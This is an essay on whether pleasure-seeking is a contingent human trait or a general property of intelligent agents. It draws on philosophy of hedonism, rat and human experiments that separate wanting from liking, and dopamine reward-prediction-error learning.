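# Is Pleasure-Seeking a Contingent Human Trait or a General Property of Intelligent Agents?

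## What the claim says and how it can be tested

Pleasure-seeking is the tendency of people and other animals to look for and repeat what feels good and to avoid what feels bad. Philosophers have argued since ancient Greece about how much of human behavior it explains, and psychologists, economists and neuroscientists have built theories on it. An agent is anything that chooses actions based on what they bring about, such as a person, a crow or a chess program. Pleasure-seeking might be an accident of how some agents evolved, or any intelligent agent might show it.

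The general claim is old. Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher and legal reformer, opened his *Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789) by writing that "Nature has placed mankind under the governance of two sovereign masters", pain and pleasure. Sigmund Freud, the founder of psychoanalysis, based his successive models of the mind on pleasure and "unpleasure", and in 1895 tried to imagine their equivalents in the nervous system.

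The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism* distinguishes two claims that Bentham conflated. Motivational hedonism, also called psychological hedonism, is the claim that people ultimately act only to gain pleasure and avoid displeasure. Ethical hedonism is the claim that only pleasure is good in itself and only displeasure is bad in itself. Only the motivational claim bears on how minds work, and neither claim implies the other. Someone could believe that people pursue only pleasure and deplore it, or believe that only pleasure is good in itself and complain that people waste their lives pursuing fame.

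### The drift toward what feels good

Bentham's version of the claim, that pleasure and pain determine what people do, is stronger than everyday observation supports. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises two difficulties for it. Weakness of will often stops people from acting on their motives, and people are poor judges of what will please them. Deliberately pursuing pleasure can even leave a person with less of it than they would otherwise have had, which philosophers call the paradox of hedonism.

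A statistical claim is easier to defend. Suppose someone chooses between A and B many times in similar circumstances, and A usually feels better. Then the odds of choosing A over B tend to rise. The rise is irregular, because on any given day the person may choose B out of habit, duty, curiosity or error. It also has a limit, because pleasures fade with repetition and appetites are satisfied. The claim is about averages over many choices and implies nothing about what the person has in mind when choosing.

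Here the drift differs from most of what philosophers have called hedonism. Garson (2016), in *Two Types of Psychological Hedonism*, distinguishes what a desire is about from what makes it last. On "inferential hedonism", a person wants a warm meal or a friend's recovery only because they believe it will bring them pleasure. On "reinforcement hedonism", people can want a friend's recovery for its own sake, but such an ultimate desire lasts only because it is associated with pleasure. The pleasure may come from imagining the desire fulfilled. A monk who never has sex may still want it all his life because the thought of it pleases him.

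The drift resembles reinforcement hedonism but is looser and omits the word "only". It is even closer to a remark by the philosopher Hugh LaFollette that people cut back on an activity, including moral activity, if it does not in the end satisfy them. That remark prompted Garson's distinction. In *The Truth in Psychological Egoism*, LaFollette observes that loving parents and even self-sacrificing saints usually get great satisfaction from what they do, whatever their motive.

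Garson also describes a finding that would undermine reinforcement hedonism, namely that a single cause produces both the pleasure and the strengthening of the desire. The pleasure would then play no part in strengthening the desire. The same doubt applies to the drift. Behaviour could move reliably toward what feels good without the feeling causing the movement, and an agent with the underlying cause but no feeling would then drift in the same way.

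### Pleasure, valence, reward, preference, utility

Pleasure is a mental state that feels good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pleasure* (2005) applies the word to all joy, gladness, liking and enjoyment. It warns against thinking mainly of sweets and caresses, because a person's background mood and small changes in it matter more to how life feels. A test that looked only for thrills would therefore miss most human pleasure.

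Valence is the positive or negative side of a mental state, which makes it pleasant or unpleasant. Pains, moods, emotions and felt desires all have it. Carruthers (2018), in *Valence and Value*, finds only two accounts general enough to cover all these cases. Valence may represent things as good or bad, without requiring any concept of goodness, or it may be an intrinsic quality of experience. The choice between these accounts matters when asking which other minds could have valence, because very different physical systems can carry representations, but nobody knows which could have the intrinsic quality.

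A reward signal is a quantity that a brain or a program uses to strengthen or weaken behaviour. Experimental psychologists use "reward" in much this sense, for a cause of reinforcement, according to a review of the philosopher Timothy Schroeder's book *Three Faces of Desire* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. A reward signal doesn't have to be felt. For example, when the gut detects sugar or fat, it signals structures deep in the brain without the eater noticing. Carruthers calls this unconscious pleasure in *Pleasure and Desire*, but if pleasure has to feel good to someone, the gut's signal is only a reward signal.

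A preference is a ranking of outcomes that guides choice, with or without a feeling. The most widely held philosophical theory of desire does not require a feeling either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the theory holds that to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring it about. Someone who wants tea usually finds the thought of it pleasant, but on this view wanting tea is being ready to go and make some.

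A utility function assigns a number to each outcome so that *U*(*x*) is greater than *U*(*y*) exactly when the agent prefers *x* to *y*. If an agent ranks tea above coffee and coffee above water, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent the ranking, and so do 900, 20 and 1. Neither set measures how much the agent enjoys tea. For choices under risk, the numbers also represent which gambles the agent would accept, but they still don't measure feeling.

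### Four scopes

The claim that pleasure moves "us" needs to specify who "we" are. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism* considers two answers, human beings only and all entities. The wider answer implies that if an entity has motives, they are pleasure and pain, so every motivated creature, whether human, parrot, shark or extraterrestrial, must be capable of both. The entry limits the claim to human beings to avoid this implication. Its current version does the same, but concedes that it is "a good question" why humans in particular should be oriented toward pleasure.

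Between those two answers lie others, and four scopes are worth keeping apart:

- Universal: every possible agent has the trait. One coherent description of an agent without it refutes the claim.
- Convergent: natural selection, or the training of artificial systems, tends to produce the trait, with exceptions. The evidence has to come from independent origins, such as separate lineages or separate training methods.
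- Shared: animals with similar brains have the trait because they inherited the same machinery. Comparative neuroscience can settle this.
- Human-only: the trait depends on something peculiar to people. One clear case in another species refutes the claim.

A trait that is not peculiar to humans is not necessarily general, though people often infer that it is. It may still be contingent, meaning that it could have been otherwise. Vertebrate eyes, including those of fish, birds and people, have a blind spot because the nerve fibres run in front of the light-sensitive cells and must leave through a gap in the retina. Octopus eyes evolved separately, with the fibres behind the cells, and have no blind spot, so seeing does not require one.

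Pleasure-seeking could be common among animals without being a general property of intelligent agents. Humans, monkeys and rats inherited much of their reward machinery from a common ancestor, so finding it in all three is evidence of only one origin. Conversely, a trait found in only one species isn't necessarily an accident of that species' history. Only humans do written arithmetic, but any species that built spacecraft would probably need something like it.

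### Seven parts of the tendency

Pleasure-seeking also has distinct parts, such as ranking outcomes and feeling pleasure, and some may be common to all intelligent agents even if others are not. An argument that every agent must rank outcomes in some way would not show that every agent feels pleasure.

| Part | Test of generality |
|---|---|
| Evaluating signal: an internal mark of better and worse | Can an agent act well with nothing inside it that ranks states or outcomes? |
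| Felt quality: the signal feels good or bad | Would behaviour change if the signal stayed and the feeling went? |
| Learning from the signal: past reward changes later behaviour | Can an agent act well if past reward has never shaped it? |
| Choice by anticipated feeling: options win by how they promise to feel | Can an agent compare futures without predicting its own feelings in them? |
| Own state as target: the agent aims at the feeling itself | Offered the feeling without the event that normally causes it, does the agent accept? |
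| Noise: the seeking is irregular | Does the irregularity disappear with more time, information and computing power? |
| Limits: satiety, boredom and the like | Does the seeking level off in an agent with no bodily needs to fill? |

Several of these occur together in human choice. According to Carruthers, a person weighing an option imagines it, the brain's evaluative networks respond with some degree of pleasure or displeasure, and that response becomes part of how the person represents the option. One episode thus contains an evaluating signal, usually a felt quality, and a choice that depends on the signal.

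People who choose an option by how they expect it to feel may still be aiming at something other than the feeling. A driver who relies on the fuel gauge wants fuel in the tank, and would gain nothing by bending the needle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on pleasure similarly observes that pleasure generally motivates people to pursue the ends they find pleasant to envision, rather than pleasure itself. Such choices are therefore weaker evidence of pleasure-seeking than they seem.

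### How to make the claim true and empty

If pleasure is defined as whatever an agent pursues, then every agent that pursues anything seeks pleasure by definition. A chess program would take pleasure in checkmate, and no possible agent could be a counterexample. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likens this to Humpty Dumpty in *Through the Looking-Glass*, whose words mean whatever he chooses. Critics can still object, in different words, that some agents pursue things other than what feels good to them.

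Serious theories of pleasure can lead to the same result less openly. Heathwood (2006), in *The reduction of sensory pleasure to desire*, analyses a sensory pleasure as a sensation that its subject wants to be having. Similarly, he holds that being pleased that something is so consists in wanting it to be so and believing that it is. Any agent that wants a result and learns that it has succeeded would then be pleased, with no further requirement about how success feels. Addiction is a problem for this analysis of human pleasure, since addicts can go on getting what they crave without enjoying it. Using the analysis as a premise about all agents would also assume most of what needs to be proved.

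Other philosophers link desire to pleasure in their account of what desire is. Carruthers draws on the science of human and animal affect to argue that a desire is a representation of an outcome with pleasure built into it. Galen Strawson argues from the nature of mind that desire requires consciousness, and that pleasure and displeasure are the conscious states most closely tied to it. If either view is right about the word "desire", an agent without pleasure has no desires. Neither view settles whether such an agent could still have preferences and act on them skilfully.

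The claim can also become empty if every choice is counted as evidence for it. Suppose a man must choose between wrestling training, which he expects to hurt his knees, and staying at home with a plate of linguine. A hedonist can explain staying by the pleasure of the linguine and going by some hidden satisfaction in training. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy connects this with the philosopher Karl Popper's complaint that psychoanalysis ruled out no possible behaviour. The solution is to identify pleasure by something other than the choice it is meant to explain, such as the person's own report, facial reactions or brain activity.

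If pleasure is a feeling that researchers can identify separately from pursuit, they still need to explain why animals pursue it. Natural selection can explain why animals that already seek pleasure came to enjoy nutritious food. It is harder to explain why they seek pleasure and avoid pain rather than the reverse, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Defining pleasure as whatever animals pursue removes this puzzle, but then the claim that they pursue pleasure has no content.

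### Morillo's empirical hedonism

Carolyn Morillo, a philosopher at the University of New Orleans, accepted these terms and defended hedonism as a theory that evidence could overturn. She published "The Reward Event and Motivation" in *The Journal of Philosophy* in 1990 and a book, *Contingent Creatures*, in 1995.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on desire reconstructs Morillo's 1990 argument as a conceptual step followed by an empirical one. The conceptual step is that desires explain actions, and do so non-trivially, so a desire must be distinct from the action or the tendency to act. The empirical step identifies what in the brain explains action. On Morillo's theory, episodes of pleasure are identical to releases of the chemical messenger dopamine by the brain's reward system, and these releases, together with beliefs, initiate action. Pleasure therefore explains action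 in the way desire is thought to, and Morillo concludes that desires are episodes of pleasure.

Morillo's *Contingent Creatures* treats pleasure as a distinct, noncognitive quality of experience that is essential for all positive motivation. The book also defends the ethical claim that pleasure is the only intrinsic nonmoral good in the lives of humans and many other sentient creatures. One chapter is titled "Psychological Hedonism as an Empirical Theory", and another describes contingent creatures as "reward event systems". The evidence comes from brains with reward centres, so the theory most naturally applies to creatures with such brains. An agent whose actions started in some other way would fall outside the theory's scope and would not refute it.

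The weak point is the claim that dopamine release is identical to pleasure. Activity in the reward system coincides with pleasure, and stimulating the system with drugs or electrodes produces pleasure. These findings favour the claim, but they are equally what we would expect if the system merely caused pleasure. Other evidence counts against the claim. Some pleasure-giving drugs work independently of the reward system, and rats deprived of their reward system still appear to enjoy tastes. This is one of several signs that partly separate brain systems produce liking and wanting.

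Schroeder accepts much of Morillo's picture, including a single reward system behind both action and pleasure, but he takes the system's output to be a form of unconscious learning and pleasure to be one of its effects. On this view, a creature that can neither move nor feel could still have desires, as long as it can represent things and learn from reward in the right way. In *Psychological Hedonism Refuted by Philosophy and Neuroscience, Working Together* (2014), Schroeder later argued that brain research and some philosophical principles jointly refute motivational hedonism even for human beings. Morillo's reading implies that an animal that loses the reward event loses pleasure itself, whereas Schroeder's implies that it loses only one of pleasure's usual causes and could still enjoy its food.

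## How pleasure and wanting come apart in the brain

Morillo and Schroeder would disagree about whether an animal that had lost its dopamine could still enjoy its food. Neuroscientists have run versions of this experiment, and they interpret the results by distinguishing wanting from liking, which usually occur together. Wanting is the motivation to get something, which shows in how hard an animal will work for it. Liking is the pleasure the animal feels on getting it.

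### Self-stimulation

In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner discovered by accident that a rat with an electrode in one part of its brain kept repeating whatever action switched on the current. Sizer (2013) reports in *The Two Facets of Pleasure* that the electrode was in the medial septum and that the rats preferred the current to food, water, mating and care of their young. Sizer also says the rats would have starved if left in the apparatus, though that observation probably comes from later experiments. Olds and Milner thought they had found a pleasure centre. Later work connected self-stimulation with neurons that release dopamine, and by the 1980s the dominant theory was that dopamine produced the pleasure of food, sex and drugs.

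The rats worked for the current, but their behaviour did not show whether they did so because each pulse felt good or because it left them with an urge for another. Human patients can describe what they feel. In studies from 1972 and 1986, doctors gave patients a button that stimulated sites near the striatum, a structure deep in the brain that receives much of its dopamine. The patients pressed it almost continually, sometimes doing nothing else. *Liking versus Wanting*, an unpublished paper by Carruthers, follows a later interpretation of these cases, in which the patients showed little sign of enjoyment, reported no pleasure, and mainly felt an urge to press again. The cases are few and old, and researchers at first interpreted them as evidence of pleasure.

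Feeding experiments allow better control. Electrical stimulation of the lateral hypothalamus, a region that helps regulate appetite, makes rats eat avidly. If it did this by making food taste better, the rats should show more signs of enjoying the food. *What is the role of dopamine in reward* (Berridge and Robinson, 1998) describes how Berridge and Valenstein looked for such an increase and found none. If anything, the rats reacted to tasty food with more disgust during stimulation.

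### Reading liking from the face

These signs are facial expressions. Human babies make different faces in response to sweet and bitter tastes on the day they are born, before they could have learned to control their faces for other people's benefit. Apes and monkeys make similar faces, and rats make related ones. Sugar makes a rat stick out its tongue rhythmically or to the side and lick its paws. Bitter quinine makes it gape, shake its head, rub its chin and flail its forelimbs. Researchers count ambiguous movements, such as letting the liquid dribble out, as neutral.

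To measure these reactions, Berridge and Robinson run a thin tube into the rat's mouth, infuse one millilitre of solution over a minute, film the mouth from below with a mirror, and score the film in slow motion. The rat doesn't have to do anything to get the solution, so the score doesn't depend on whether it would have made an effort to get it. Lever pressing, choice and food intake cannot separate liking from wanting, because an animal that refuses to work for food might dislike it or might lack the motivation to get it.

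These expressions track an evaluation of the taste and are not mere reflexes. Rats still make the basic faces after surgery has disconnected the forebrain from the brainstem, but in intact rats the faces change with experience. A sweet taste that has been followed by nausea starts to provoke gapes, and this change requires the forebrain. This doesn't establish whether the rat feels anything. Berridge and Robinson write "liking" in quotation marks for the measured reaction because they don't assume that it is conscious.

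### Small sites for liking, a wide system for wanting

The brain produces liking at a few small sites, which researchers call hedonic hotspots. One is in the nucleus accumbens, in the lower part of the striatum. Morphine injected into the shell of the accumbens, its outer part, makes rats show more signs of liking sweet tastes. According to *Exploring wanting and liking during positive human-animal interactions*, opioid stimulation of the shell makes rats want food more, but it increases liking only when applied to one quarter of the shell's medial part. Another hotspot is in the ventral pallidum, a neighbouring structure. Damage there makes even sugar provoke disgust. The orbitofrontal cortex, above the eyes, and the insula, a fold of cortex at the side of the brain, also contain hotspots.

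Wanting depends on a larger system than pleasure does. Dopamine neurons in the midbrain send fibres to the accumbens, the rest of the striatum and other forebrain regions. Berridge and Robinson proposed that dopamine gives a reward, or a cue for it, "incentive salience", which makes it attractive and hard to ignore. The smell of coffee that draws someone into a café has incentive salience, whether or not the coffee turns out to be good. Dopamine may also act as a teaching signal, and researchers disagree about how the two roles fit together.

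The evidence that wanting can increase without liking is stronger than the evidence that liking can increase without wanting. Raising dopamine makes rats pursue or eat more food without increasing their liking expressions. Carruthers describes the reverse for the hotspots, where stimulation increases enjoyment but not the amount eaten. But Berridge and Robinson report that opioids, and tranquillisers such as diazepam, make rats both like their food more and eat more of it, so extra liking often brings extra wanting with it.

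### Rats without dopamine

In a 1998 study, Berridge and Robinson injected 28 rats with a toxin that destroys dopamine neurons and 10 others with a harmless solution. Most of the rats given the toxin stopped eating. Such rats can still walk, chew and swallow, but they will starve even with food in front of them, so the experimenters fed them by stomach tube. An earlier experiment had removed only about 85% of the dopamine, and critics could attribute any remaining pleasure to the dopamine that was left, so the researchers analysed only the 12 rats that refused all food until the tests ended, 17 days after surgery.

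These rats made as many liking expressions to sugar as healthy rats did, made more when the solution was stronger, and showed normal disgust at quinine. On average they had lost 90% of the dopamine in the neostriatum, the larger part of the striatum, and 74% in the accumbens. Only three had lost more than 99% in both. That is a small sample, but those three still responded to sugar, and the larger group showed no sign that liking declines as dopamine is lost. The eight rats that had lost more than 98% in the neostriatum averaged 5.9 liking expressions, compared with 3.3 for the healthy rats.

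Berridge and Robinson then tested whether the forebrain was still evaluating tastes. They gave eight of the depleted rats a new sweet solution and followed it each time with an injection that causes nausea. After three pairings, the rats gaped when they tasted the solution, as healthy rats did after the same treatment. In a third experiment, diazepam increased the depleted rats' liking expressions as usual.

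So an animal can lose nearly all its dopamine and stop pursuing food, yet still like sugar. This counts against Morillo's claim that pleasure is dopamine release. Human studies that rely on what people say, rather than on their facial expressions, support the same conclusion. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) reviews studies in which suppressing dopamine reduced how much people said they wanted food or drugs but not how much they said they liked them. Patients with Parkinson's disease, which depletes dopamine, gave normal ratings to sugar and milkshakes even when they were apathetic about such rewards.

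### A cue for a taste the rats had only disliked

The dopamine-depleted rats liked rewards without seeking them. The opposite case, seeking something without liking it, bears more directly on whether pursuit needs pleasure. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Mike Robinson and Berridge (2013) tested for this using salt. (Berridge's co-author on the reviews is Terry Robinson.) Their 12 rats learned that when one metal lever slid out of the wall, with a distinctive sound, a solution about three times as salty as seawater would enter their mouths. A second lever predicted sugar and a third predicted nothing. The rats began to approach and nibble the sugar lever. They turned away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

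After at least 50 pairings, the researchers injected the rats with two drugs that mimic severe salt deficiency, a state these rats had never been in. The next day, they presented the levers without any solution. The rats approached the salt lever the first time it appeared, sniffed and nibbled it, and pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. They showed no new interest in the other two levers. Once their salt balance had recovered, the salt lever repelled them again, though less strongly than before.

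Memories of pleasure cannot explain this, because the solution had only ever been disgusting. Robinson and Berridge use a model in which the current state of the body and brain enters the calculation directly. Leaving out a term for later rewards, it is:

*wanting* = *r* + log *κ*

Here *r* is the learned value of the cue and *κ* (kappa) represents the current state. In the state the rats were trained in, *κ* is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the cue keeps its learned value. Suppose that value is −2 and salt deficiency raises *κ* to 20. The natural logarithm of 20 is about 3, so the cue is now worth about −2 + 3 = +1. Multiplying *r* by *κ* would instead have lowered the cue's value to −40.

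Anticipated pleasure is harder to rule out than remembered pleasure. More than 80% of the rats made liking expressions toward the end of the salt lever's appearances, as if already tasting something good, and they did like the solution when the researchers later infused it. The experiment therefore shows that rats can want something they have not liked before, but not that they can want it without any liking at all. Brain activity does not rule out anticipated pleasure either, since in a separate group of rats it increased most in the part of the accumbens that contains the liking hotspot.

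Dopamine's role here is also uncertain. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens had no effect on salt appetite. This is compatible with the result on cues, since the experiment tested appetite for salt rather than attraction to a cue. But it suggests that some wants don't depend on dopamine in the accumbens.

### Rats that pursue a source of pain

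In *The central amygdala recruits mesocorticolimbic circuitry for pursuit of reward or pain*, Warlow, Naffziger and Berridge (2020) studied the central amygdala, which takes part in both fear and appetite. They used optogenetics, a technique that makes neurons sensitive to light so that a laser can switch them on. Some rats could choose between sugar and cocaine. Rats whose laser came on with the sugar pursued sugar and ignored cocaine, and those whose laser came on with the cocaine did the reverse. By the fourth day they chose the laser-paired reward 87% of the time, while control rats, whose neurons did not respond to the light, chose the two about equally.

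Other rats encountered a metal rod wrapped in electrified wire, and the laser came on whenever they were within two centimetres of it. Control rats touched the rod once or twice and then stayed away, and many kicked bedding over it. The stimulated rats took an average of five shocks on the first day, seven on the second and eight on the third. Most of them nibbled or chewed the rod and were shocked in the mouth. They flinched at the shocks and soon came back. When the researchers put a barrier in front of the rod, all five stimulated rats in that test climbed over it. The rats also worked to hear a sound that had accompanied the shocks. Once the laser was off, they began to avoid the rod.

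Wanting the laser alone does not seem to explain why the rats touched the shock rod. When Warlow and colleagues let 29 rats switch the laser on by touching a harmless spout, only seven did so reliably. *Wanting what hurts* (Nguyen and Berridge, 2025) reports a replication from the same laboratory, in which stimulated rats took about 14 shocks a day and controls fewer than two. In the replication, a majority worked for the laser alone, but those that did not were attracted to the rod almost as strongly as those that did. Any of the rats could have had the laser without the pain by staying close to the rod and not touching it, but none did.

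The central amygdala can dampen pain, so pain relief is another possible explanation, but two findings count against it. The rats still flinched, and in a different experiment by Warlow and colleagues, the same stimulation made rats freeze for longer at a tone that predicted a foot shock, whereas a painkiller should have reduced their fear.

Nguyen and Berridge also argue that the shocks made the rod more attractive, because stimulated rats touched a harmless dummy rod no more than control rats did. This argument is less convincing, since the stimulated rats touched the dummy 18 to 20 times, more often than they touched the electrified rod. That comparison is rough because shock sessions stopped at 20 shocks. The counts would also fit if the laser removed the rats' normal avoidance of painful things. The barrier and the sound are better evidence of attraction.

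Warlow and colleagues think the rats probably wanted the rod rather than the pain it caused. The animals sometimes held back a paw, as if to avoid a shock, before curiosity brought them too close. The rod only hurt them, and the researchers call the result perhaps the strongest demonstration so far that wanting can occur without liking. Some of the active brain regions contain liking hotspots, so the case against hidden enjoyment depends on the rats' behaviour and on an earlier finding that this stimulation did not increase liking expressions to sugar.

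### Doses that people cannot feel

People, unlike rats, can report what they feel. In a 1991 experiment by Lamb and colleagues, which Robinson and Berridge describe in their 2024 review, opioid users worked for a very low dose of morphine even though they said it had no effect and must be a placebo. They did not work for the actual placebo. Lamb and colleagues concluded that morphine can reinforce behaviour even when people report feeling no effect, so its reinforcing power does not seem to come from euphoria.

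Cocaine users behaved similarly in a study by Fischman. One button delivered saline and the other a dose of cocaine too low to produce any reported pleasure or measurable effect on the heart and circulation. The users said both buttons were worthless and often insisted that they had tried them equally, but they had pressed the cocaine button more.

The users were not pursuing a pleasure they recognised, and they did not even know that they preferred one option. They may still have felt a pleasure too faint to notice or remember, and so did not report it, and they had presumably enjoyed the same drugs at higher doses before.

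### Disputes about the two systems

Together these experiments support the limited conclusion that even mammals can seek something without enjoying it. An animal's pursuit of something is therefore not enough to show that it gives the animal pleasure. The conclusion does not depend on rats alone, although much of the rat evidence comes from Berridge's laboratory and its collaborators.

According to *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, wanting normally works by influencing reward value, and the exceptions often involve artificial interference with dopamine or conditions such as addiction to amphetamine and cocaine. The shock-rod rats fit this description, since their behaviour depended on a virus, an optical fibre and a laser. One clear exception is still enough to show that liking is unnecessary for wanting, but in ordinary life pleasure may be a reliable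 guide to what healthy animals seek.

The systems also influence each other. Expected pleasure, based on past liking, can drive motivation. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* reports that a cue for a reward can produce some liking as well as wanting. Bodily need also changes what tastes good, so water is more pleasant when a person is thirsty. In a human brain imaging study, *What a stimulus predicts, not what it depicts, determines striatal reward signals*, the accumbens responded most clearly to cues for food that participants went on to accept, while part of the prefrontal cortex responded most to the arrival of juice. The researchers did not ask participants how much they liked the juice, so they describe the link between these responses and wanting and liking as tentative.

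Robinson and Berridge's theory of addiction holds that repeated drug use can make the dopamine system over-responsive to drug cues, so that wanting grows while liking stays the same or declines. Critics argue that this doesn't explain heroin addiction, citing a brain-imaging study in which people addicted to heroin got a euphoric high from a 50-milligram dose that had no detectable effect on dopamine in the striatum. In *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?*, Robinson and Berridge (2026) answer that these participants were long-term users on methadone, tested a day after their last dose, when tolerance can mask a dopamine response. They cite other studies in which opioids did raise dopamine, but concede that the human evidence is sparse and somewhat contradictory.

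This dispute matters less to the link between pleasure and pursuit than it might seem. If the critics are right, some wanting does not need dopamine, and pairing dopamine with wanting and opioids with liking is too simple. But a high without a detectable rise in dopamine is further evidence that dopamine is not pleasure. One morphine study did find a rise, but people with larger dopamine responses reported less of a high.

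Sizer objects instead to the vocabulary, and uses "pleasure" for both systems, covering the excitement of pursuit as well as the satisfaction of attainment. An animal that wants without liking would then still have one kind of pleasure. Many people enjoy looking forward to things, and Berridge and Robinson discuss dopamine-boosting drugs that cause euphoria as a possible problem for their theory. But if pleasure has to feel good, the excitement of pursuit counts only when it feels good. That may not have been so for the patients who kept pressing their buttons, who reported an urge, or for the cocaine users, who reported nothing.

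### Carruthers on liking and choice

Someone who thinks that pleasure guides choice could accept all these results and say that the pleasure comes earlier, when a person chooses. According to Carruthers in *Liking versus Wanting*, the evaluative networks that respond when a person imagines an option also produce liking for a present experience. Liking can therefore help to set a goal, even if a separate system drives the person to pursue it.

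The reply accounts for a good deal of ordinary human choice. It would explain why people drift toward what feels good, and it doesn't have to equate dopamine with pleasure to do so. But it covers only some goals, as Carruthers himself argues. His main thesis is that a cue can also set a goal directly, with no pleasant thought of the result. For example, he plays solitaire as a break on days when he is writing. After deciding that he has played enough, he often finds himself in another game, bored, expecting no pleasure from winning, and not at all reluctant to return to work.

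Some addicts are in a more serious version of this state. Carruthers concludes that habit cannot explain it, because an addict who cannot inject a drug will snort it instead, which a fixed routine would not allow. A simple emotional impulse, like the urge to run from a bear, does not explain the elaborate plans some addicts make. He concludes that the addict has something like an intention to take the drug, which the sight of drug equipment can trigger.

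Carruthers cites an experiment on rats that had learned to pull a chain for food as evidence that animals form goals in this way. After experimenters gave the rats a drug that would make the food disgusting, they kept pulling the chain until they tasted the food again. If they had been imagining the food and reacting to the thought, they should have stopped at once.

The salt-deprived rats don't fit this pattern, because they changed their behaviour immediately, before tasting anything. Carruthers's direct route can't explain the change either, because it requires the lever to trigger a goal through stored reward, and the salt had never been rewarding. The rats' liking expressions suggest that the lever reminded them of the salty taste and that their brains re-evaluated it in light of the new need. That is closer to choice by anticipated liking, so Carruthers's reply may explain more animal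 behaviour than he claims.

It does not account for the shock-rod rats, which gave no sign of expecting to enjoy the rod, or for the addict who plans for hours to get a drug and expects no pleasure from it. Past pleasure may have helped to establish the addict's goal, but the addict now pursues the drug without liking it or expecting to like it.

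## How reward signals produce noisy seeking

Past rewards can affect later choices only if the brain keeps a record of them. In most theories of learning, this record is a value, an estimate of how much reward an action or situation leads to. An animal corrects the estimate by comparing the reward it gets with the reward it expected, and uses the corrected estimate to make later choices.

### One turn of the loop

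Suppose a crow comes across a new litter bin. It expects nothing from the bin, so the bin's value starts at 0. The crow looks inside and finds food worth 1. The prediction error is the reward received minus the reward expected, in this case 1 − 0 = 1. The crow's brain then moves the value part of the way toward the reward:

new *V* = old *V* + *α*(*r* − old *V*)

Here *V* is the value, *r* is the reward and *α* (alpha) is the learning rate, which sets how far a single experience changes the estimate. With a learning rate of 0.2, the bin's value is now 0.2, and the crow is a little more likely to choose it next time. If the crow finds food again, the error is 0.8 and the value rises to 0.36. After many finds, the value is close to 1 and the error is close to 0. If someone then starts emptying the bin early, the errors turn negative and the value falls.

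If a light always comes before food, a rat learns that the light predicts food. If an experimenter then adds a sound to the light, and food still follows, the rat learns almost nothing about the sound. Leon Kamin discovered this effect, called blocking, in the 1960s. Learning by mere repetition cannot explain blocking, but learning from errors can, because the light already predicts the food and leaves no error to learn from.

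The simple rule works when reward comes straight after the action. In a maze, a wrong turn may cost nothing until the rat reaches a dead end many steps later, and the rat then has to work out which turn was the mistake. Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, describe a solution that Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto brought into psychology in the early 1980s, called temporal-difference learning. The value of a place is now the sum of all the rewards the rat can expect from there onward, with later rewards counting for less. The error at each step is:

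*δ*(*t*) = *r*(*t*) + *γV*(*t* + 1) − *V*(*t*)

*V*(*t*) is the value of the place where the rat is, *r*(*t*) is any reward it gets there, and *V*(*t* + 1) is the value of the place it reaches next. The discount factor *γ* (gamma), between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Suppose *γ* is 0.9 and the rat walks from a passage worth 5 to a junction worth 8, finding no food. The error is 0 + 0.9 × 8 − 5 = 2.2, so the rat raises its estimate of the passage's value. If the passage had led to a dead end worth 0, the error would have been −5. The rat can therefore correct its estimates long before it reaches any food. *Frustration due to reward prediction error*, a book chapter that applies machine-learning theory to suffering, gives the example of a cleaning robot that heads for a dusty room and finds the door locked.

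None of the terms in the formula is a feeling. The reward can be juice in a monkey's mouth or a number in an artificial learner's program. In animals, natural selection largely determines what counts as a reward. The learner only has to become more likely to repeat whatever led to positive errors. It does not have to want the reward signal or know that it exists.

### The dopamine recordings

Schultz and colleagues compared the formula with recordings from single dopamine neurons in awake monkeys. In one task, a monkey had to touch a lever after a light came on, and then received a drop of fruit juice. At first, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the juice arrived. After several days of training, the monkey reached for the lever as soon as it saw the light, and the neurons now fired when the light came on instead of when the juice arrived. When the monkey made a mistake and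 got no juice, the neurons fired below their resting rate when the juice should have come.

The formula predicts all of this. Unexpected juice is more reward than was predicted, so the error is positive. Once the light predicts the juice, the error is positive when the light comes on, because value jumps and nothing predicted the light. The error is then zero when the juice arrives as predicted. If the juice doesn't arrive, the reward is less than predicted, so the error is negative.

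Expected juice caused no burst, though a thirsty monkey presumably enjoys it too, which is a further reason not to equate dopamine with pleasure. The neurons also responded the same way to juice and to a piece of apple, so their signal did not identify the reward.

Later experiments tested whether these bursts cause learning. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) describes one in which Steinberg and colleagues used light to stimulate rats' dopamine neurons during a blocking procedure, which normally keeps rats from learning about a new cue. With the stimulation, the rats learned about it. In other experiments, inhibiting the neurons had the effect of a disappointing outcome.

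The original account is nonetheless incomplete. Only 55 to 80% of the neurons that Schultz and colleagues recorded showed each response, and later work found that dopamine neurons with different targets behave differently. In 2013 researchers found that dopamine in the accumbens climbs steadily as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects, even though the prediction error should then be zero. A small change to the formula can accommodate the climb if value rises increasingly steeply near the goal. Dopamine neurons also respond when an animal receives a different reward from the one it expected, even if the two are about equally good.

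Some results are harder to reconcile with the loop above, in which every extra pairing of cue and reward should add to learning. *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* found that mice learned more from each reward when rewards were further apart. Over a fixed period, the total amount they learned did not depend on how many times the cue and reward had occurred together. The study explains its results with a model in which the brain looks back from a reward to its likely causes. Cone, Clopath and Shouval (2024), in *Learning to express reward prediction error-like dopaminergic activity requires plastic representations*, propose another model, partly because the standard one assumes that the brain has a ready-made set of timers for every stimulus.

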